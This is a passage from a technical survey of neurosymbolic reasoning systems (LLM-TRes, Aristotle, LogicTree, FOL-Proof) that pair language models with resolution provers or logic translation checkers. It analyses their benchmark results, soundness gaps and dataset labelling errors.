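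But LLM-TRes also found a seven-step proof that x *is* imaginary, with a score of 0.923. One step cancelled ¬Complex(x) against ¬Imaginary(x), which would be correct only if everything that isn't imaginary were complex. The other six steps matched identical predicates, so BART must have given this false implication a probability of 0.923. LLM-TRes still chose the right answer because the false proof used every clause of the correct one, plus the rule about complex numbers and the false implication, and the false implication lowered its score. In a problem where only the correct proof needed BART to fill a gap, and BART scored that step at 0.90, LLM-TRes would choose a false proof with a score of 0.923.

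The two scores add up to far more than 1, so neither can be the probability that its conclusion is true. They only rank the proofs. If the claim scored 0.04 and its negation 0.03, LLM-TRes would answer True, although neither proof is convincing. LINC would answer Uncertain if Prover9 found no proof of either. Contradictory premises could give both sides a score of 1. Requiring a minimum score would let LLM-TRes answer Unknown, but in the example about x the minimum would have to be above 0.923 to exclude the false proof.

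### Results on recipes, deductions and causes

Toroghi and colleagues tested LLM-TRes on three tasks:

- *Recipe-MPR* has 500 requests like the one for seafood, each with five recipes to choose from.
- *ProntoQA* tests deduction from lists of facts and rules. The researchers used 500 questions with rules that are true in the real world, from the part of the dataset with the longest proofs.
- *COPA-SSE* asks which of two effects an event is more likely to have. For example, if a pen ran out of ink, did the writer use a pencil or sign their name?

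The table compares LLM-TRes with chain of thought, with BART's judgement of whether the facts imply the query, and with LAMBADA, a system in which a language model chains rules backward from the query. It gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Recipe-MPR | ProntoQA | COPA-SSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.4 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Chain of thought, Llama 3 8B | 76.8 | 71.8 | 83.9 |
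| Chain of thought, Mistral 7B | 68.9 | 90.2 | 64.3 |
| Chain of thought, Gemma 7B | 46.0 | 58.8 | 81.8 |
| LAMBADA, GPT-3.5 Turbo | – | 58.0 | – |
| BART alone | 68.2 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| LLM-TRes | 82.2 | 99.0 | 88.8 |

LLM-TRes scores between 6 and 25 points higher than BART alone, which is the most useful comparison for judging what the proof search adds. However, LLM-TRes also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write the clauses, so its results don't come from a small model alone.

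The ProntoQA score depends little on BART, since the dataset supplies every rule and most steps match exactly. An ordinary prover could do the same. Toroghi and colleagues left out LINC and Logic-LM because, they say, those systems can't reason with common sense, but ProntoQA doesn't require it. The paper attributes the few failures to the language model's trouble with *contraposition*, the inference from "if A then B" to "if not B then not A".

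They also checked by hand the reasoning behind each method's first 20 correct answers on each dataset. LLM-TRes's proofs were right in all 20 cases on Recipe-MPR and ProntoQA, and in 18 on COPA-SSE. For chain of thought with GPT-3.5 Turbo, the reasoning was right in 17 cases on Recipe-MPR, 12 on ProntoQA and 16 on COPA-SSE. This check covers only questions with correct final answers, so it can't show how often LLM-TRes selects a bad proof.

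When the researchers removed up to six rules from the ProntoQA problems, LLM-TRes had to rely entirely on BART to fill the gaps. Its accuracy fell but usually remained higher than that of Mistral, the best of the other methods.

LLM-TH gives a clearer measure of this ability. It also handles relations between things, and it checks that variables stand for compatible types, so that a rule about small vehicles doesn't match a fact about small animals. The researchers built one knowledge base of more than 32,000 rules about subjects such as food and medicine, and another of more than 12,000 about geography. With all the rules present, LLM-TH answered every question correctly. After the researchers removed one necessary rule per question, it still answered 97% and 95% correctly.

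The best language models that retrieved rules and then reasoned in English got 77% and 68%. When the researchers gave these models all the relevant remaining rules, the best scores rose to 94% and 89%. Much of LLM-TH's lead therefore came from finding the right rules rather than from better use of common sense.

### When BART is wrong

Stickel's proof of soundness doesn't cover LLM-TRes, because BART can be wrong, but a weaker guarantee holds. Cancelling Catfish(stew) against ¬Seafood(stew) has the same effect as adding the premise that all catfish is seafood and resolving with it. So if the clauses are correct, each finished proof is a valid proof from the original premises plus one extra premise for every step that matched different predicates. A reader can list the extra premises and judge each one. If they and the original premises are all true, so is the conclusion.

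A false extra premise can make the premises contradict each other, and contradictory premises entail every claim. In the question about x, the extra premise was that everything that isn't imaginary is complex. The rules already state that complex numbers are imaginary, so everything would have to be imaginary, including x. But the other rules imply that x is not imaginary. FoVer tests the common knowledge it adds for contradictions of this kind, but LLM-TRes has no such test.

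Canoğlu and Qara's system uses Prover9 to recheck answers of Uncertain, and they measured how often contradictions cause errors in this step. The recheck changed 378 answers, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the formulas contradicted each other, and because Prover9 tried the claim before its negation, the answer became True every time. Another 28 changes gave the right answer but also rested on contradictory formulas. In most of these 69 cases, the contradiction was already in the translation of the original premises. A consistency test would detect all 69 contradictions, but it can't detect a false premise that contradicts nothing, such as "all garlic dishes have a kick".

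The translation into clauses can also go wrong before BART is involved. The prompt has GPT-3.5 Turbo write "Bob is a cat" as cat(x), which as a clause means that everything is a cat. This is harmless in a problem about a single thing, but with facts about both Ana and Ben, it would give each of them the other's properties.

Another option is to let the language model give no verdict. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025), a language model assesses simple statements such as Analgesic(ibuprofen) and can leave a gap where it has no answer, as it should for a statement about an unknown "compound7". Monitored(warfarin) may also produce a gap, even if the model has learned that doctors monitor patients who take the drug, because the formula doesn't express this clearly.

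*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026) instead has the language model use feedback from a solver to write missing premises as full clauses. These premises can take almost any form, whereas BART can only link one phrase to another.

Many everyday premises may have no single right answer. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) notes how heavily LLM-TRes relies on entailment probabilities, and rejects the assumption that everybody would agree on the missing premises. It counts a claim as true if more people would conclude that it is true than false. Under that definition, whether garlic shrimp has a kick depends on how many people would conclude that it does.

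## Aristotle: searching from the claim and from its negation

In LLM-TRes, ordinary code carries out the resolution steps and a language model judges which phrases conflict. *Aristotle* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reverses these roles, so that ordinary code looks for complementary clauses and a language model resolves them. The system uses only the stated premises and adds no common knowledge.

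Xu and colleagues wanted a language model to do the inference because external provers reject formulas with syntax errors. In their earlier system, SymbCoT, a language model translates the problem into formulas and then reasons about them step by step in writing, without a prover. It follows a single line of reasoning and can't go back after a mistake. Tree of Thoughts, a general method for language models, allows going back. The model proposes several next steps, and an evaluator picks the most promising ones. But the evaluator is unreliable and may pick a step that contains a mistake. Aristotle has no evaluator because each search just looks for a contradiction.

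### Which parts use a language model

Aristotle has four parts:

1. The *Translator*, a language model, writes the premises as facts and rules and the claim as a query. Every predicate has a truth value as its last argument, so "Dave is not nice" becomes Nice(Dave, False).
2. The *Decomposer*, also a language model, converts the result into clauses, including the Skolem step.
3. The *Search Router* is ordinary code. It matches patterns in the text to find clauses that contain the same predicate with the opposite truth value.
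4. The *Resolver*, again a language model, substitutes for the variables, cancels the complementary pair and joins the remaining literals.

The second and fourth parts do mechanical work that a short program could do exactly, as the teaching prover in NLTK does. Xu and colleagues used a language model instead to show that such models can reason with symbols at every stage.

Each problem needs two starting clauses, the claim and its negation. Aristotle negates the claim after converting it to a clause. This is safe because the claims are simple facts about named things, so the program only has to swap True and False. A claim such as "someone was ill" would have to be negated before conversion.

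### Both searches for "Dave is not nice"

Xu and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three premises:

- If someone is green, they are nice: ¬Green(x) ∨ Nice(x)
- If someone is smart, they are green: ¬Smart(x) ∨ Green(x)
- Dave is smart: Smart(dave)

The claim is that Dave is not nice, ¬Nice(dave). The search from the claim takes three steps:

| Current clause | Clause found by the code | Resolvent written by the language model |
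|---|---|---|
| ¬Nice(dave) | ¬Green(x) ∨ Nice(x) | ¬Green(dave) |
| ¬Green(dave) | ¬Smart(x) ∨ Green(x) | ¬Smart(dave) |
| ¬Smart(dave) | Smart(dave) | empty clause |

The claim that Dave is not nice contradicts the premises, so the premises prove that he is nice. The search from the negation starts with Nice(dave) and ends immediately without a contradiction, because no clause contains ¬Nice.

Aristotle combines the results of the two searches as in any two-sided test. In this example, only the search from the claim found a contradiction, so the answer is False. If both searches find a contradiction, the answer is "Self-Contradictory". This name is slightly misleading because the premises are contradictory, not the claim.

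### Choosing the next clause

Like GFaiR's search, each of Aristotle's searches is a form of linear resolution with a set of support. If Aristotle finds several complementary clauses, it uses the shortest first and saves the others on a backup list. When the current line of reasoning has no complementary clause left, it goes back to that list. It stops when it derives the empty clause, the list is empty, or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

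In the dinner problem, the search from ¬Soup(ana) first gives ¬Guest(ana) ∨ Fish(ana). This clause has two possible partners, Guest(ana) and ¬Fish(y) ∨ ¬Ill(y). Aristotle resolves it with the shorter one, gets Fish(ana), and reaches the empty clause two steps later without using the backup list. It would need the list if Dave's problem also had the premise that funny people are nice and it tried that rule first. It would then get ¬Funny(dave), find no partner, and return to the rule about green people.

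### What "logic-complete" means

Xu and colleagues call Aristotle "logic-complete" in the paper's subtitle, meaning that formulas and logical rules are used in every stage, from decomposition through search to resolution. This is different from refutation completeness, which Aristotle lacks.

Aristotle lacks factoring, which merges two literals within a clause. Its Resolver only cancels one literal in each of two clauses. Suppose the premise is that nobody served anyone who served them, ¬Served(x, y) ∨ ¬Served(y, x), and the claim is that Ana served herself. The premise rules this out, because x and y can both be Ana. Factoring would reduce the premise to ¬Served(x, x), which contradicts the claim in one step.

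Without factoring, resolving Served(ana, ana) with the premise leaves ¬Served(ana, ana). This contradicts the claim the search began with, but the paper's algorithm looks for partners only among the premises and earlier resolvents, so it finds none and reports no contradiction. The search from the negation finds no partner either, so the answer is Unknown instead of False. A language model might happen to cancel both literals at once, which would be correct here, but the paper's rule doesn't require it.

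The search can also be unfair. Suppose nice people are kind, kind people are nice, and people who are both smart and green are nice. Dave is smart and green, so he is nice. Starting from ¬Nice(dave), the search can use either the rule that kind people are nice or the longer rule about smart, green people. It uses the shorter rule and gets ¬Kind(dave). The rule that nice people are kind then leads back to ¬Nice(dave), and the cycle repeats. Because the search always finds a partner clause to resolve with, it never turns to the backup list, which contains the rule it needs.

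Xu and colleagues suggest raising the round limit when a search stops too early. In this example, no limit would be high enough unless the program also recognised clauses it had already derived. The published description includes no such test.

When a search reaches the limit, Aristotle records that no contradiction exists, although the search has only failed to find one. A missed contradiction can turn True or False into Unknown, or Self-Contradictory into a definite answer. The limit gives the right result when a search would otherwise run forever on a claim that the premises leave open. But for problems without functions, such as Dave's, an exact program could prove that the verdict is Unknown.

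### An error in the printed algorithm

The algorithm in the paper adds every resolvent to the premises. This is sound within a single search, and it helps because linear resolution sometimes needs an earlier result. But the algorithm searches from the claim first and shows no step that restores the original premises before it searches from the negation. The clauses added during the first search follow from the premises *together with the claim*, so they may be false even when all the premises are true.

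Suppose the rules are "A implies B" and "B implies A", and the claim is A. The correct verdict is Unknown, since A and B may both be true or both be false. If each search has its own round limit, the printed algorithm does the following:

| Search | Current clause | Partner | Resolvent |
|---|---|---|---|
| from the claim | A | ¬A ∨ B | B, added to the premises |
| from the claim | B | ¬B ∨ A | A, added to the premises |
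| from the negation | ¬A | A | empty clause |

After two steps, the search from the claim returns to A. It repeats this cycle until it reaches the limit, without finding a contradiction. By then, A is among the premises. The search from the negation selects A over ¬B ∨ A because A is shorter, and immediately derives the empty clause. Only this search finds a contradiction, so the verdict is True, even though the proof of A assumes A.

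The algorithm appears this way in both the version published in 2025 and a later revision, but the released software probably doesn't have this problem. Xu and colleagues tell users to run the search program twice, once on a file with the claims and once on a file with their negations. Each run saves its own results, and another script combines them. By this description, no resolvent passes from one search to the other.

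The printed algorithm has other slips. It never advances its round counter, and when it finds no partner, it tries to take one from an empty list. It is therefore unlikely to be an exact copy of the program that produced the results.

### Results on ProntoQA, ProofWriter and LogicNLI

Xu and colleagues tested Aristotle on 500 problems from ProntoQA, 600 from ProofWriter and 300 from LogicNLI. They used the ProntoQA problems with five-step proofs about invented categories. For example, Alex is a tumpus, every tumpus is a vumpus, and three more rules of this kind lead to dumpuses, which are not shy. The answer to a ProntoQA problem is always True or False. The ProofWriter problems came from the part of the dataset with the longest proofs.

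LogicNLI is the hardest of the three. In *Diagnosing the First-Order Logical Reasoning Ability Through LogicNLI*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) filled logical templates with random names and adjectives, then corrected the English by hand. The problems include phrases such as "either … or" and "if and only if". Each problem has one of four labels, which are equally common and defined by the same rule that Aristotle uses. The fourth label, *Paradox*, applies when the premises prove both the statement and its negation.

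The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first with GPT-4 and then with GPT-4o. In Cumulative Reasoning, the model builds on its own intermediate results over several rounds.

| Method | ProntoQA | ProofWriter | LogicNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 77.4 / 89.6 | 53.1 / 48.7 | 49.0 / 53.0 |
| Chain of thought | 98.9 / 98.0 | 68.1 / 77.2 | 51.0 / 61.0 |
| Chain of thought, majority vote | 93.4 / 99.6 | 69.3 / 78.3 | 57.3 / 64.3 |
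| Cumulative Reasoning | 98.2 / 99.6 | 71.7 / 82.2 | 62.0 / 61.0 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 97.6 / 98.6 | 70.3 / 69.0 | 52.7 / 56.7 |
| SymbCoT | 99.6 / 99.4 | 82.5 / 82.3 | 59.0 / 58.7 |
| Logic-LM | 83.2 / 83.2 | 79.7 / 72.0 | – |
| Aristotle | 99.6 / 99.6 | 86.8 / 88.5 | 68.3 / 70.7 |

ProntoQA was too easy to separate the better methods. On ProofWriter, Aristotle scored 4.3 points higher than SymbCoT when both used GPT-4, and 6.2 points higher when both used GPT-4o. On LogicNLI, it solved 19 more of the 300 problems than the next-best method with both models. Aristotle also worked with other models, reaching 89.5% on ProofWriter and 69.0% on LogicNLI with Llama 3.1 405B, and 86.5% and 61.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

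These models are now several generations old, and the LogicNLI scores were modest even at the time. In the original study of that dataset, Tian and colleagues measured human accuracy at 77.5%. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the task, reached 68.3%.

The comparison also lacks a strong system that leaves all the deduction to exact code, since Logic-LM is the only system of that kind in the table. On other samples from ProofWriter, LINC with GPT-4 and FoVer with GPT-4o both scored above 95%, well ahead of Aristotle. Letting a language model carry out the resolution steps therefore brought no visible gain in accuracy over using a prover or SMT solver on this dataset.

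### The cost of each step

With GPT-4, Aristotle averaged 11.65 steps per ProofWriter problem, 52.6% fewer than Tree of Thoughts and 30.5% fewer than Cumulative Reasoning. Starting from the claim helps because the search skips premises unconnected to it.

Each step on ProofWriter used about 3,077 tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. At 11.65 steps per problem, resolution alone used roughly 36,000 tokens. The number of tokens per step hardly varied, probably because most of them were the same instructions and solved examples each time. Searching for complementary clauses used no tokens, and neither would resolving the clauses with code.

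Xu and colleagues also checked by hand whether single steps were correct in 100 randomly chosen cases. Tree of Thoughts got about 70% right, while Aristotle's accuracy was nearly perfect. The sample is too small to show how reliable a whole search is. Even if all 100 steps had been correct, the true error rate per step could be as high as about 3%. At that rate, about three in ten searches of 12 steps would contain at least one mistake.

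### What happens without each part

Xu and colleagues measured what each part contributes by replacing the parts one at a time with a simpler prompt to GPT-4o. Replacing the Search Router, so that the language model had to look for relevant premises itself, reduced accuracy the most, from 88.5% to 37.7% on ProofWriter and from 70.7% to 39.1% on LogicNLI.

GPT-4o could solve many of the problems on its own, scoring 77.2% on ProofWriter with chain of thought and 48.7% when it answered directly. The system without the router did worse than either, and not much better than guessing among three answers. This is probably because the Resolver needs a clause with a literal it can cancel, and a premise can be relevant without providing one. If the Resolver doesn't get such a clause, the search fails and the system becomes more likely to answer Unknown.

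Replacing the Decomposer or the Resolver also lowered accuracy, though by less. The Decomposer mattered more on LogicNLI, where the sentences have a more complicated structure, and the Resolver mattered more on ProofWriter, where they are simpler.

### Where the errors came from

Xu and colleagues examined Aristotle's mistakes with GPT-4o on ProofWriter and LogicNLI. They found five kinds, listed here from the most common to the least:

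- *False contradictions*: a search reports a contradiction where, according to the dataset's label, there should be none.
- *Search errors*: a complementary clause exists, but the code doesn't find it.
- *Translation and conversion errors*: the formulas or clauses misrepresent the English. These were more frequent on LogicNLI.
- *Too few rounds*: the search stops before it reaches the contradiction.
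- *Resolution errors*: the language model resolves two clauses incorrectly.

Many search errors arose because the language model wrote unexpected symbols, such as typesetting commands, that didn't match the code's text patterns. Xu and colleagues criticise external provers for much the same weakness. But a prover reports a syntax error, which a system like Logic-LM can send back to the model for correction. If Aristotle's code skips a badly formatted clause, the search continues without it.

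Most resolution errors involved a wrong substitution. In one example, resolving ¬Smart(gary) with Smart(gary) ∨ ¬Nice(x) should give ¬Nice(x), which means that nobody is nice. The language model unnecessarily replaced x with Gary and wrote ¬Nice(gary). Xu and colleagues warn that such a mistake can lead to incorrect conclusions later. It can do so only by causing the search to miss a contradiction. The step is sound because ¬Nice(gary) follows from ¬Nice(x), but ¬Nice(gary) cannot cancel Nice(ben), whereas ¬Nice(x) could.

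### Are the datasets to blame for the false contradictions?

Most of the errors were false contradictions. They usually occurred on problems labelled True or False, when both searches reported a contradiction and Aristotle answered Self-Contradictory. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how the datasets were built, since the creators made sure that the premises prove the labelled answer but may not have made sure that they fail to prove the opposite.

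(Their explanation swaps the two searches in one place. It expects a False claim to produce a contradiction in the search from the negation, whereas the paper's own rule and the example about Dave put it in the search from the claim. A system that made this swap would get almost every True and False answer wrong, so the slip must be confined to the text.)

On LogicNLI, the explanation is plausible. Tian and colleagues considered only reasoning "from cause to effect" when they assigned the labels, so they applied rules forwards, which can miss contradictions that resolution finds. One of their examples has these premises, including a fact that they add to create a paradox:

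- Anna is static: Static(anna)
- Static people are clever: ¬Static(x) ∨ Clever(x)
- If anyone is clever, Bob is not good: ¬Clever(x) ∨ ¬Good(bob)
- People who are not good are round: Good(x) ∨ Round(x)
- Bob is not round (the added fact): ¬Round(bob)

If the claim is that Anna is clever, forward reasoning proves it from the first two premises and never proves that Anna is *not* clever, so the dataset's method would label it True. Aristotle's search from the negation also proves the claim, by way of ¬Static(anna). But its search from the claim derives ¬Good(bob), Round(bob), and then the empty clause, so Aristotle would answer Self-Contradictory. The test would count this answer as an error, even though the premises do contradict each other.

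Tests of FoVer showed that the labels in *ProofWriter* (2020), which come from synthetic logic programs, have the same weakness. But faulty labels can't account for most of Aristotle's errors on that dataset. FoVer also uses full logic, so where a label conflicts with full logic, a correct answer from FoVer would be marked wrong too. With GPT-4o, FoVer got only 4.5% of its ProofWriter sample wrong for any reason, including code that didn't run, while Aristotle got 11.5% wrong with the same model. If the two samples are comparable, faulty labels explain at most about two-fifths of Aristotle's errors.

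Mistakes by the language model can also produce false contradictions. A wrong translation can make consistent premises contradict each other, as in Canoğlu and Qara's system. The Resolver could also drop a literal and write a clause that is too strong, although the hand check suggests this was rare.

The error in the printed algorithm would have the same effect. Suppose Dave's problem had the extra premise that nice people are smart. The search from the claim that he is not nice would leave ¬Smart(dave) among the premises. The search from the negation would then derive Smart(dave) from Nice(dave) and cancel it against the leftover clause, so the verdict would be Self-Contradictory instead of False.

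Leftover clauses can't explain all the false contradictions, even if the software did share them between searches. When the claim is true, everything derived from it already follows from the premises, so the leftover clauses can't cause a false contradiction. But Xu and colleagues report false contradictions on problems labelled True as well as False. To find the cause of each one, one could check the translation by hand and run a prover on the premises alone. If the premises contradict each other, the error is in the dataset. Otherwise, it is in Aristotle.

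### When the premises leave something out

Xu and colleagues also tested Aristotle on two datasets with more natural problems. On FOLIO, it scored 76.5%, compared with 75.0% for chain of thought. On LogiQA, whose questions rely heavily on common sense and unstated assumptions, it scored 31.2%, compared with 65.6% for chain of thought.

Missing premises cause the same trouble for Aristotle as they did for LINC in the problem about Harry and *Walden*. Xu and colleagues plan to add the missing facts from the internet or databases of common knowledge. These additions would need the same scrutiny as FoVer's.

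### Later systems

*LogicTree* (He and Roy, 2025) returns to reasoning forwards from the facts. For each fact, a language model selects the rules whose conditions that fact at least partly meets, then derives one new fact at a time. If a rule needs a second fact, the program looks for it among everything derived so far, including results from other branches. In a separate prompt, the model checks whether the new fact confirms or contradicts the claim. Like Aristotle, LogicTree answers Unknown when it reaches its step limit.

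With GPT-4o, LogicTree scored 97.0% on ProofWriter and 78.7% on LogicNLI. The LogicNLI figure isn't directly comparable with Aristotle's 70.7%, because He and Roy used only problems whose answer is True, False or Unknown. Forward reasoning also suits these datasets because their labels come from it. While proving that Anna is clever, it would not detect the contradiction in the premises about Anna and Bob, so its answer would match the label.

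Their results also cast doubt on one of Aristotle's baselines. When He and Roy ran Tree of Thoughts with GPT-4o, it scored 91.0% on ProofWriter, compared with 69.0% in the Aristotle study. This 22-point difference is larger than Aristotle's lead over Tree of Thoughts in the Aristotle study. The samples and prompts differed, so this doesn't show that Aristotle is worse, but the size of its lead depends on how the researchers set up Tree of Thoughts.

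Other researchers have kept the exact solver and tried to improve the translation. *NL2LOGIC* (2026) describes a system that uses syntax trees to guide a language model as it writes first-order formulas. Its tests on LogicNLI, ProofWriter and FOLIO measure how many formulas a solver can run and how many final answers are correct. In one comparison, the new translator replaces only the translation step of Logic-LM.

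## FOL-Proof: checking the translation into logic

A formula can run without errors, and even lead to the right answer, while misrepresenting the sentence it came from. A prover can't notice this because it never sees the English. Take "A turtle has a shell and can swim". As Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, point out, the annotation guidelines for MALLS, a dataset of English sentences paired with formulas, accept this translation:

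∃x (Turtle(x) ∧ Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))

The first formula means that at least one turtle has a shell and can swim. The sentence is about turtles in general, so its translation should be ∀x (Turtle(x) → (Shell(x) ∧ CanSwim(x))). If Tim is a turtle, this second formula proves that Tim can swim. The first neither proves nor disproves it, so a two-sided test would return Unknown, which is correct for that formula even though the formula mistranslates the sentence.

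A reversed implication can do more harm. MALLS translates "A vacation is relaxing if it includes beautiful scenery and enjoyable activities" as:

∀x ((Vacation(x) ∧ Relaxing(x)) → (BeautifulScenery(x) ∧ EnjoyableActivities(x)))

Given the premise that Ana had a relaxing vacation, a prover can now prove that it included beautiful scenery. Every step is valid, and Lean would confirm the proof. But the English sentence doesn't support the conclusion, since Ana may have relaxed by staying in bed.

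### How often translations are wrong

Both examples come from formulas that researchers treat as correct. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, checked 275 FOLIO entries and 100 MALLS entries by hand and found wrong formulas in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. A FOLIO entry can contain a set of premises, so the error rate per sentence is lower, about 18% if each faulty entry has one faulty sentence. A syntax check would have missed three-quarters of the faulty FOLIO entries and nearly all of the faulty MALLS entries, because their syntax was valid.

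When the researchers corrected the formulas and vocabulary in FOLIO, Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the dataset rose from 50.9% to 74.2%, so much of the apparent model error was error in the dataset.

Models do make real mistakes, however. In the 2025 study, they received the predicates with their meanings and only had to write the formula. The model o3-mini correctly translated 94% of the sentences from a set of logic exercises and 80% of those from FOLIO. If errors were independent, even 94% accuracy would leave only about 54% of ten-sentence problems free of mistakes.

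### One sentence, several correct formulas

Deciding whether a translation is wrong is harder when the sentence itself is ambiguous. "Every student read a book" has two readings:

- *Any book*: ∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Book(y) ∧ Read(x, y)))
- *One book*: ∃y (Book(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Read(x, y)))

If the only students are Ana, who read only *Emma*, and Ben, who read only *Dracula*, the any-book formula is true and the one-book formula is false. Either can be a correct translation, but a test that compares a model's formula with a single reference would mark one of them wrong.

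The choice of predicates also allows different translations. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) discuss the sentence "Every student passed some exam". A translator can write Passed(x, y) for a student and an exam, or merge the relation and the exam into PassedSomeExam(x). The merged predicate works for this sentence alone but, like GermanPolitician in the LINC study, doesn't connect to other premises.

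In the audit of the two datasets, 17.8% of FOLIO entries and 51% of MALLS entries contained ambiguous English. For example, "some pets are not mammals" may mean at least one pet or at least two, and "if" in a definition may mean "if and only if".

### How FOL-Proof works

FOL-Proof, by Clark and Katz, derives the possible readings of a sentence without a language model, then tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them:

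1. Check the form of the model's formula. It must have valid syntax, a quantifier for every variable, and the same number of arguments each time a predicate appears.
2. Parse the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large set of rules that linguists wrote by hand. If the sentence has several structures, the parser returns several analyses. In "Every student saw a teacher with a telescope", either the seeing or the teacher may involve the telescope.
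3. For each analysis, list the possible orders of the quantifiers. This step gives the any-book and one-book readings.
4. Turn each reading into a formula by fixed rules. "Every" becomes ∀ with an implication, "a" becomes ∃ with "and", and "no" becomes ∀ with an implication to a negation.
5. Match the predicate names. "Saw" and "see" count as the same predicate, but synonyms don't, and the program never splits or merges predicates. It therefore can't match PassedSomeExam(x) with a reading that uses Passed(x, y).
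6. Have Z3 test whether the model's formula is equivalent to each reading.

The rules in step 4 also depend on the dataset. RuleTaker treats "the cat" as the name of one animal, while ProntoQA uses a predicate, Cat(x). Clark and Katz wrote a set of rules for each dataset with a language model's help, and tried them on cases from that dataset. They then kept the rules fixed, but their results partly reflect this preparation, and a new kind of text may need new rules.

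### Equivalence as two refutations

Two formulas are equivalent when each entails the other. Checking this takes two refutations, one of the first formula with the negation of the second, and one of the second with the negation of the first. FOL-Proof combines them into a single Z3 query that checks whether the formulas can differ in truth value. A result of "unsat" means the formulas are equivalent.

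Suppose the language model wrote the one-book formula, and FOL-Proof first compares it with the any-book reading. Z3 doesn't use resolution, but resolution shows clearly why the one-book formula entails the other:

| No. | Clause | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Book(b) | one-book formula |
| 2 | ¬Student(x) ∨ Read(x, b) | one-book formula |
| 3 | Student(s) | negated any-book reading |
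| 4 | ¬Book(y) ∨ ¬Read(s, y) | negated any-book reading |
| 5 | Read(s, b) | 2 and 3, with s for x |
| 6 | ¬Book(b) | 4 and 5, with b for y |
| 7 | empty clause | 6 and 1 |

The refutation in the other direction fails because the any-book reading can be true while the one-book formula is false, as with Ana and Ben. Z3 therefore returns "sat", and FOL-Proof moves on to the next reading, which is identical to the model's formula, so FOL-Proof accepts it. A one-way test would have accepted the first comparison too, and in general would miss mistakes that only make a formula stronger.

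### Four verdicts

FOL-Proof returns one of four verdicts:

- *InvalidCandidate*: the formula fails the check in step 1.
- *Certified*: the formula is equivalent to at least one reading.
- *NotDerivable*: the program has searched all the readings, and the formula differs from every one that it could turn into logic.
- *Abstain*: the program can't tell.

The checker must abstain if the grammar can't parse the sentence, if the rules can't express any of the readings, or if the search is incomplete. By default, it considers at most 20 parses and 120 readings. It also abstains if Z3 reaches its three-second limit on a reading and no other reading matches. Z3 can time out even though the formulas contain no functions, because they may still need Skolem functions.

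Abstaining keeps a timeout from counting as evidence of a bad translation. But if the rules can express only some readings, FOL-Proof skips the others and can still return NotDerivable instead of abstaining. It may then reject a correct formula because it skipped the matching reading.

### Tests with deliberate errors

Clark and Katz took correct formulas and changed one thing in each. They swapped two arguments, added or removed a negation, reversed an implication, dropped a condition, changed a quantifier, or replaced a name or predicate. For the ProofWriter and ProntoQA formulas, they used Z3 to confirm that each change altered the meaning. They also built LongFaithCheck, a set of 1,000 correct and 1,000 altered formulas for longer sentences with seven to ten predicates.

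The table compares FOL-Proof with three checks that use the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The first number is the percentage of correct formulas accepted, and the second is the percentage of altered formulas rejected.

| Check | ProofWriter | ProntoQA | LongFaithCheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Model judges the formula directly | 80.1 / 97.8 | 94.6 / 98.4 | 98.8 / 49.9 |
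| Round trip from formula to English and back | 90.3 / 22.0 | 93.1 / 17.3 | 4.9 / 96.0 |
| Model compares the clauses of the original with a back-translation | 53.0 / 86.3 | 97.7 / 97.6 | 59.1 / 68.4 |

FOL-Proof's perfect scores apply only to sentences it can handle. When Clark and Katz gave it all 8,049 of ProofWriter's own sentence–formula pairs, it certified 77.8% and abstained on the rest. It never abstained on the ProofWriter test with altered formulas, so that test must have left out the sentences it can't handle.

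The language-model checks were also at a disadvantage because they used Qwen2.5-7B, a small, old model. In the audit of FOLIO, Gemma 4 31B marked only about 3% of correct formulas as wrong. It accepted about half of the formulas in FOLIO and MALLS, and more than 97% of the formulas it accepted were correct. A strong model may therefore be useful for checking translations, even of the more natural English in these two datasets. Clark and Katz report no results for FOL-Proof on either dataset.

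### Tests with real translations

Three small language models then translated sentences from RuleTaker, ProofWriter, ProntoQA and LongFaithCheck. FOL-Proof's verdicts agreed with the reference formulas in 99.7% to 100% of cases. The ProofWriter test again covered only the 4,602 sentences within the supported English.

The other checks did much worse, but many translations had errors that were easy to detect. On LongFaithCheck, 1,288 of the 3,000 translations were malformed. A rule that accepted every well-formed formula did better than all the language-model checks on LongFaithCheck and ProofWriter, when correct and incorrect formulas counted equally.

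FOL-Proof accepted 52 formulas that differed from the reference. Five were legitimate alternative readings of sentences like "Some guest thanked every cook". The other 47 involved negation:

- In five cases, it accepted "no A is B" for a sentence of the form "some A is not B".
- In 42 cases, it accepted "not all As are B" for a sentence of the form "As are not B".

The grammar allows these readings, but Clark and Katz acknowledge that people would not normally mean them. Using an unintended reading can lead to a false proof. If "some guest did not eat" becomes "no guest ate", a prover can conclude that Ana, who was a guest, did not eat. *Certified* therefore means that the formula matches a possible reading, which may not be the intended one.

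### What certification costs in answers

Clark and Katz next used FOL-Proof to decide which translations to pass to a forward-chaining program. Under the strict policy, the program answered only if the question and every premise had a certified translation. Another policy used the first translation that ran, and a third used certified translations where they existed and unchecked ones elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of questions answered, then the percentage of those answers that were correct.

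| Policy | ProofWriter | RuleTaker | ProntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified only | 25.5 / 100 | 70.2 / 100 | 56.7 / 100 |
| First translation that runs | 89.8 / 85.2 | 96.5 / 88.4 | 51.9 / 98.6 |
| Certified where possible | 89.8 / 88.0 | 96.6 / 96.1 | 87.4 / 100 |

When the system used only certified translations, every answer it gave was correct, but it left three-quarters of the ProofWriter questions unanswered. A single premise without a certified translation can block an answer. Better language models alone couldn't remove this limit, because FOL-Proof abstains on some of ProofWriter's own correct formulas.

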